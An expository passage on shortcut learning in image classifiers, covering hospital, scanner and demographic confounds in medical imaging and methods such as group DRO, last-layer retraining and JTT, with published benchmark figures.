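Hospitals differ in their machines, their image processing and the share of their patients who are ill. A medical image can therefore contain clues to the diagnosis that have nothing to do with the patient's body, and a model that learns these clues may fail at another hospital. Researchers have demonstrated this many times on stored images, but these tests don't measure how often shortcuts have harmed patients.

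### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested them on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. The labels, which came from radiologists' reports, indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of this difference arose because a Mount Sinai image was labelled positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

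The table gives each network's AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
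| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading even for the training hospitals, since the same network scored only 0.733 on one and 0.805 on the other when tested on each separately. Most comparisons in the pooled test are between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a network can get these right by recognising the hospital.

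A rule that used only the hospital each image came from would do very well on the pooled test. About 92% of the pneumonia images in that test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. If the rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, it correctly orders 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of the pairs made up of one pneumonia image and one other image. It gets about 2% wrong and ties on the rest. Ties count as half, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861.

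Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side helped it identify the hospital, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. A network could also tell images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for a single hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut.

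To test whether a network for detecting pneumonia would use the hospital as a cue, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, training hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
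| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on the pooled test, but it did no better in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The amount of accuracy they lost in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

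When the hospitals' pneumonia rates were left at their natural levels, the network trained on data from both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as the networks trained on data from only one. The shortcut clearly inflated the test score in that case, but there is no sign that pooling the data made the network worse elsewhere.

### COVID-19 from separate sources

Both hospitals in the pneumonia study had patients with and without the disease, but in many early COVID-19 datasets, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. A model could therefore label every image correctly by using any consistent difference between the sources.

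DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive X-rays had been gathered by other researchers from scientific publications and websites. The negatives came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. They trained a convolutional network of a kind used in earlier COVID-19 studies. It did well on new images from its training sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

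The Spanish images were meant to be a better dataset because the positives and negatives came from the same region. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. A network trained on the Spanish images also did well on similar images but poorly on the other dataset.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so the drop wasn't due only to infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

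Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers tested two of these cues directly:

- They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one.
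- In the positive images, the patients' shoulders tended to be at the upper edge. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700.

These changes had more effect than nearly all of the 1,000 random same-sized patches the researchers tried for comparison. The exact factors describe individual images, not the network's average behaviour.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks trained to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. It found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish positive images from one of those three, BIMCV. A carefully curated dataset can therefore still produce shortcuts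 when developers combine it with images from elsewhere.

### Recognising the machine

Even machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into the body and records the resulting sound waves. They found that four machines of one model differed in noise, laser energy and damaged sensors.

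For tests on people, the researchers used calf images taken with two of the machines. The images came from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Even after the researchers corrected the visible differences, a network could identify the machine perfectly (an AUC of 1.0). Its AUC was still 0.98 when it saw only a 3 × 3 millimetre patch, recorded at several wavelengths of light.

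The researchers then chose training images so that the machine and the disease were correlated to varying degrees. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, three quarters of the people on one machine would be ill, compared with a quarter on the other. A network trained at this level did well only when the test images had a similar or stronger correlation. The share of healthy people it correctly identified differed by 50 percentage points between the machines. Some bias appeared even at 0.25, and at 1 the network relied entirely on the machine.

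A network trained without the correlation between machine and disease performed equally well whether or not the test images had it. The study therefore shows that photoacoustic models recognised the machine instead of the disease when the two were correlated in the training data, not that they generally do so. The machine was also a much easier cue to detect than the disease, for which the AUC was about 0.77. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so machines of an identical version might differ less.

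### General-purpose medical models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and reuse its features for many tasks. If those features reflect which hospital an image came from more strongly than the disease it shows, every system built on them could learn the same shortcut.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models for tissue slides, whose appearance depends on how a laboratory stains and scans them. It introduced a robustness index, which is above 1 when biological properties, such as the type of cancer, shape a model's features more than the source hospital does. Only one model scored above 1, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models misidentified a cancer, the wrong answer tended to match images of other cancers from the same hospital.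 This is better evidence of a shortcut than the index, because it concerns the classifiers' answers rather than the models' features.

The problem persists in later models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an analysis of 20 pathology models in which none was fully robust, though those trained on more data tended to be more robust. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), even when a model's features usually reflected biology, they depended more on preparation or scanning for some images.

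Brain scans are a counterexample, because a model can recognise where a scan came from and fail on new datasets without the recognition causing the failure. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, compared eight sets of features on 17 public MRI datasets. They trained a simple classifier on 16 datasets to identify the type of scan, which depends on the scanner's settings, and tested it on the remaining one. All eight sets of features distinguished the types within a dataset, but most failed on a new one.

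Luu and Tuchinov trace the failure to features that represent the same difference in different ways. Suppose feature A separates two types of scan in one collection, while feature B separates them in another. A classifier that has learned to use A will fail on the second collection, and removing information about the scan's origin won't help. None of the four methods of removing that information improved the results. The classifier is still using a shortcut, but not one based on the scan's origin.

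*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shows that the hospital an image came from can be identified even from the output of an untrained network. Finding the hospital in a model's features is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. For this reason, *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) separately measures whether the features reveal the scanner and how well a classifier works on images from a new scanner.

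### Age, sex and race

Information about the patient can also act as a shortcut. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston collection, some to detect a particular condition, such as an enlarged heart, and others to identify X-rays free of disease. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could predict the patient's age, sex or race from each model's features.

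They compared this with the model's fairness gap, the difference between groups in how often the model labels ill patients as healthy. If a model misses 10% of cases in one group and 30% in another, the gap is 20 percentage points. The largest gaps, between age groups, reached about 30 points. Models whose features revealed more about the patient tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations the researchers highlight. Demographic shortcuts would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that they caused the gaps.

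Training methods meant to remove such shortcuts greatly reduced the gaps on new images from the same source, with little loss of overall accuracy, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. The researchers compared fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and patient attribute. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Accuracy carried over much more consistently, so a hospital could adopt a model that is accurate for its patients overall without noticing that it now misses more disease in one group.

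In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate on Stanford images. On X-rays from Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. On average, the gaps between groups at new hospitals were smaller when researchers chose the model whose features contained the least information about the patient than when they chose the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

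A model may sometimes have good reason to use patient attributes, however. Sex, for instance, affects the risk of breast cancer.

General-purpose models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On 666 X-rays, it was about as accurate as three radiologists for several conditions, but its rate of missed diagnoses varied more between groups than theirs did. In a larger collection, it more often classified women, Black patients and adults under 40 as healthy when they were ill. Patients' race could also be predicted from the model's features much more accurately than the radiologists could judge it from the images. This may explain the gaps, but the researchers did not establish that it does.

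### From stored images to patients

These studies used stored images, and none followed patients whose treatment depended on a model's answer. They show that medical models can learn shortcuts and that some then make more errors at other hospitals, but not how many patients shortcuts have harmed.

The COVID-19 models came closest to clinical use. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave judged that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. One model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason. The harm in those cases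 was mostly wasted research.

Even if few injuries were reported, models in use could still be unsafe, because a doctor who discovers a missed diagnosis may be unable to tell whether the model relied on a shortcut or the disease was hard to see.

The obvious safeguard is to test a model at hospitals that did not supply its training data. In 2024, Yang, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require such testing of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's assessment. They argued that regulators should also consider monitoring how models perform in use, including for different groups of patients.

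External testing would have exposed the pneumonia network's inflated score, but it can't detect a shortcut that works at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even at new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a model can use it and still pass an external test.

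Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous possibility. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A model could learn to detect the tube and score well wherever doctors use this treatment. In an emergency department, it might then miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

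## Can shortcut reliance be trained away?

Researchers have tried to reduce shortcut reliance by changing the training images, the loss function or only the last layer of a trained network. Several of these methods work well on benchmarks with one known shortcut. They are less reliable when nobody has identified the shortcut or when the images contain more than one.

### Repainting the training images

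If a cue no longer predicts the label in the training data, a network gains nothing by relying on it. Geirhos and colleagues applied this idea to texture with the repainted ImageNet images described earlier. A cat in these images keeps its outline, but its texture could come from any painting.

Training on these images greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias but had mixed effects on reliability. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) compares four versions of ResNet-50. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-C, described earlier, tests models on noise, blur and other distortions.

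| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Repainted images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then photographs only | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

The network with by far the highest shape bias lost almost 16 points on ordinary photographs and did slightly worse than the standard network on distorted ones. Mixing the two kinds of image gave the best results on both robustness tests. The network in the last row had no more shape bias than the standard one, yet it was more accurate on all three tests. Repainted images can therefore improve robustness without making a network follow shape when it conflicts with texture, perhaps just by making the training data more varied.

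### Minimising the largest group loss

Developers can also change the loss function instead of the images. One example, described earlier, is to add a penalty when the network's importance maps differ from human ones. A more common approach divides the training images into groups by label and cue, then focuses training on the group where the network performs worst.

The usual benchmark for such methods is Waterbirds, the set of composite pictures that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto matching or mismatching backgrounds. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report these accuracies for ordinary training:

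| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |

The average accuracy, weighted by group size, is 97.3%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network can misclassify many of them with little effect on its average loss.

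Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the largest group loss. For each group g, containing n_g images, the loss is

L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

max_g L_g(θ)

Suppose the loss is 0.1 for both groups with matching backgrounds, 0.8 for landbirds on water and 1.5 for waterbirds on land. The ordinary loss is about 0.14, but the group DRO loss is 1.5, so the network can lower it only by doing better on waterbirds on land. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, and uses these weights to scale each group's contribution to the parameter updates.

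To calculate L_g, developers need to know which group each training image belongs to. Someone must therefore have suspected that the network would rely on the background, and labelled the background in all 4,795 images. Once trained, the network classifies images without these labels.

Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training images. A large network can memorise every image, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves group DRO with almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which gender is a cue to whether someone has blond hair. With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% for both ordinary training and group DRO.

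The two methods tried for preventing memorisation were making the usual penalty on large parameters much stronger (10,000 times as strong for Waterbirds) and stopping training early. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
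| Early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

Regularisation alone made models rely much more on the shortcut. A network that cannot memorise every training image must misclassify some of them, and the ordinary loss rises least when those errors fall on the smallest groups. Group DRO penalises those errors heavily.

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, the setting that worked best, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

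After further tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy and 93.5% average accuracy on Waterbirds. Ordinary training, tuned over a similar range of settings, reached 63.7% and 97.0%. The simpler method of showing the network each group equally often reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy, so most of the gain came from balancing the groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. A network that mislabels a waterbird on land may have failed to learn what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but given the background features too much weight in the last layer.

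Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on full pictures of birds and on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the full pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained on data with no link between bird and background did only slightly better on grey, at 94.7%. Even a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the full pictures.

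Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, follows from this result:

1. Train a network on all the training images in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep everything else fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on separate images, with equal numbers from each group.

The researchers repeated the third step ten times with different balanced selections and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have extracted the features needed to recognise the birds, but the original last layer gave those features too little weight.

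The method needs group labels only for the separate images. Reusing the training images worked less well, probably because the network had already fitted them, including the exceptions. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) similarly uses one part of the training data to learn the features and another to learn the final classifier.

Training a new last layer on repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% from training the whole network on such images. The last layer's weights are therefore only part of the reason ResNet-50 is biased toward texture.

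The success on Waterbirds also depends on earlier training. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and may have learned the useful features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit above a harder image. They could usually recover the harder cue from the networks' features, even when the networks' answers did not depend on it. They could not do so in a setting close to Shah and colleagues' test of simplicity bias, in which a digit always matched the vehicle below it.

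*Peel, Don't Whack* reports a clearer failure of correcting only the last layer. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Only about one picture in 160,000 would have all four cues match the wrong animal. Correcting only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. For a network pretrained on ImageNet and tested on bird pictures with two added cues, the figures were 95.7% and 98.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for networks with broad earlier training, but not for every network that relies on a shortcut.

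### Doing without group labels

Labelling the background of every image is expensive, so several methods try to infer which images contradict the shortcut. Networks often learn the shortcut first, so Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network for a limited time, collects the training images it misclassifies, and trains a second network on a set that includes many copies of those images.

On Waterbirds, the first network's errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but the published figures imply that about half of all its errors were waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Waterbirds are uncommon overall in the training set, so JTT works partly by correcting the imbalance between the two labels. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the set of errors, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each error with a random image from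 the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups mattered much more than which images were used.

Learning from Failure, or LfF, trains two networks side by side. The loss for network B gives extra weight to images that B already finds easy, which encourages B to rely on the shortcut. The other network, D, then gives each image the weight

weight = loss of B / (loss of B + loss of D)

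For a cow on grass, B might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 and D a probability of 0.7. Their losses are about 0.01 and 0.36, so the image gets a weight of 0.03. For a cow on sand, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.5. The losses are then about 3.00 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. D therefore learns mostly from images on which the shortcut fails.

Spectral decoupling, proposed in the *Gradient Starvation* paper described earlier, penalises large output scores instead of looking for such images. This prevents a network from becoming extremely confident by using one easy cue and neglecting the others.

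The table shows the published Waterbirds results for each method. The figures for ordinary training, JTT and LfF come from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Tuning images | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| LfF | Tuning images | 91.2% | 78.0% |
| JTT | Tuning images | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning images | 93.5% | 91.4% |
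| Last-layer retraining | Separate images for the last layer and tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |

JTT and LfF train without group labels, but these results depended on group labels for a separate set of images, which the researchers used to choose settings such as the length of training. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% for JTT and 44.1% for LfF. JTT needed few labelled images, though. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with 119 labelled images and fell to 76.0% with half as many.

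Other details have large effects. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and makes no useful errors. Updating the list of errors every 20 epochs while the second network trained lowered worst-group accuracy to 72.1%, no better than ordinary training.

*Peel, Don't Whack* retested several of these methods, using the same optimiser for each and always taking the network from the end of training. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 80.6%, group DRO 86.3% and last-layer retraining 92.2%. On CelebA, JTT reached 49.8%, compared with the 81.1% reported by Liu and colleagues. Last-layer retraining was the least sensitive to the change in procedure, probably because it has only one main setting to tune.

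### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real photographs contain many cues. Li and colleagues used their pictures of city and country cars to test methods against two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. The table shows how many percentage points each method's accuracy fell below its in-distribution level when one or both cues were misleading.

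| Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| JTT, errors after one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, errors after two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |

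Group DRO with labels for only one cue reduced reliance on that cue but more than doubled the loss from the other. JTT's results reversed when its first network was trained for two epochs instead of one. After one epoch, that network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, so its errors were mostly on images with misleading backgrounds. After two epochs, its answers matched the two cues about equally often.

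Li and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet, but the evidence there is weaker. Adding a watermark to images of cartons raised ResNet-50's accuracy on them by 30 points, and by 36 points after they retrained its last layer on repainted images. The gain may have grown because repainting can make a watermark more conspicuous. ImageNet's standard test set has only 50 images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three images. Many of the other increases they report on ImageNet are also small.

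A network that adds up evidence behaves this way. Suppose the car contributes 2 points to the right answer, the background 3 and the nearby object 2.5. A misleading cue subtracts its points, and a negative total means a wrong answer.

| Misleading cue | No correction | Background ignored | Both cues ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Nearby object | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
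| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

At first, the background outweighs a misleading object. Once the network stops using the background, the object alone can mislead it, but the lowest total has still risen from −3.5 to −0.5.

*Peel, Don't Whack* proves this pattern for a simple linear model. Making the model ignore another shortcut can harm particular groups, but it never lowers worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues' results with group DRO fit this, since accuracy on images where both cues were misleading improved even when the method increased reliance on one shortcut. In bird pictures with a watermark as a second cue, training a network to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Training the network to ignore both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

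These results only partly answer the objection. A hospital whose images contain many misleading watermarks but few misleading backgrounds would be worse off if its model were corrected only for backgrounds. The side effects can also be large. In a version of the cat and dog pictures with eight added cues, training the network to ignore four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

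Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, a method for dealing with several shortcuts. It alters the training images differently for each known shortcut, such as by swapping backgrounds or adding watermarks, and trains a separate last layer on each type of alteration. Another classifier estimates which type of change a new image shows and weights the last layers accordingly. On the car pictures, the losses fell to 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. But the researchers had to know every shortcut in advance, and the training alterations were very similar to the changes in the test.

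Wang and Lu's Evidence Reset method also requires prior knowledge, in the form of a mask showing where the cue is in each new image. It repairs the network's internal activity at that position before the lock-in described earlier. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method designed to weaken several shortcuts in transformers, not eliminate them, and does not establish how the shortcuts interact.

### Shortcuts nobody has named

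No method can identify a shortcut from images and labels alone, because a project could use the same bird pictures and labels to sort birds by species or by habitat. A method also needs information or an assumption about which cues should matter.

*Peel, Don't Whack* uses other AI models to find possible shortcuts. It first compares images that a classifier gets wrong or is unsure about with images that it classifies confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model uses the differences to guess which cues affect the classifier, such as the background. The procedure then edits the suspected cue and checks whether this changes the classifier's output more than an irrelevant edit does. If so, it retrains the classifier on the edited images.

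The procedure correctly identified the shortcuts: the background in Waterbirds, both cues in the car pictures, and gender in CelebA. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of other methods. ShortcutProbe, published in 2025, also works without group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | City and country cars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
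| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| *Peel*, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | not available |
| *Peel*, AI-generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

The best results came from exact edits, which use the same operations that created the benchmark pictures. A developer working with ordinary photographs would have to rely on AI-generated edits, which did much worse. The editor was the main problem, since only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. ShortcutProbe did well on all three datasets here, but did not improve results on two versions of Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures with misleading backgrounds.

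Faulty edits can also lower accuracy. In the watermarked bird pictures, the researchers deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other type in 5% of the edited images but kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when the network was trained to ignore only the background. People therefore need to check a sample of the edits, even if the rest of the procedure is automatic.

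It is hard to say which method is best overall. Steinmann and colleagues found that researchers rarely compare similar methods, and that many methods differ in what they assume is known about the shortcut. A model that scores well on a test for a known shortcut also may not be using the intended cue, because it may have switched to a shortcut that nobody tested.

A correction may not survive further training either. In Park and colleagues' experiments with textured photographs, described earlier, models first trained without a predictive texture lost most of the benefit after one epoch of training with one. The benefit lasted longer on simple textured digits. After one such epoch, a small convolutional network first trained with a mostly unreliable texture still correctly named 63.3% of digits with conflicting textures, compared with 3.2% for a network trained only with matching textures.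 Developers who adapt a corrected model to new data therefore need to check that data for the same shortcut and retest the model afterwards.
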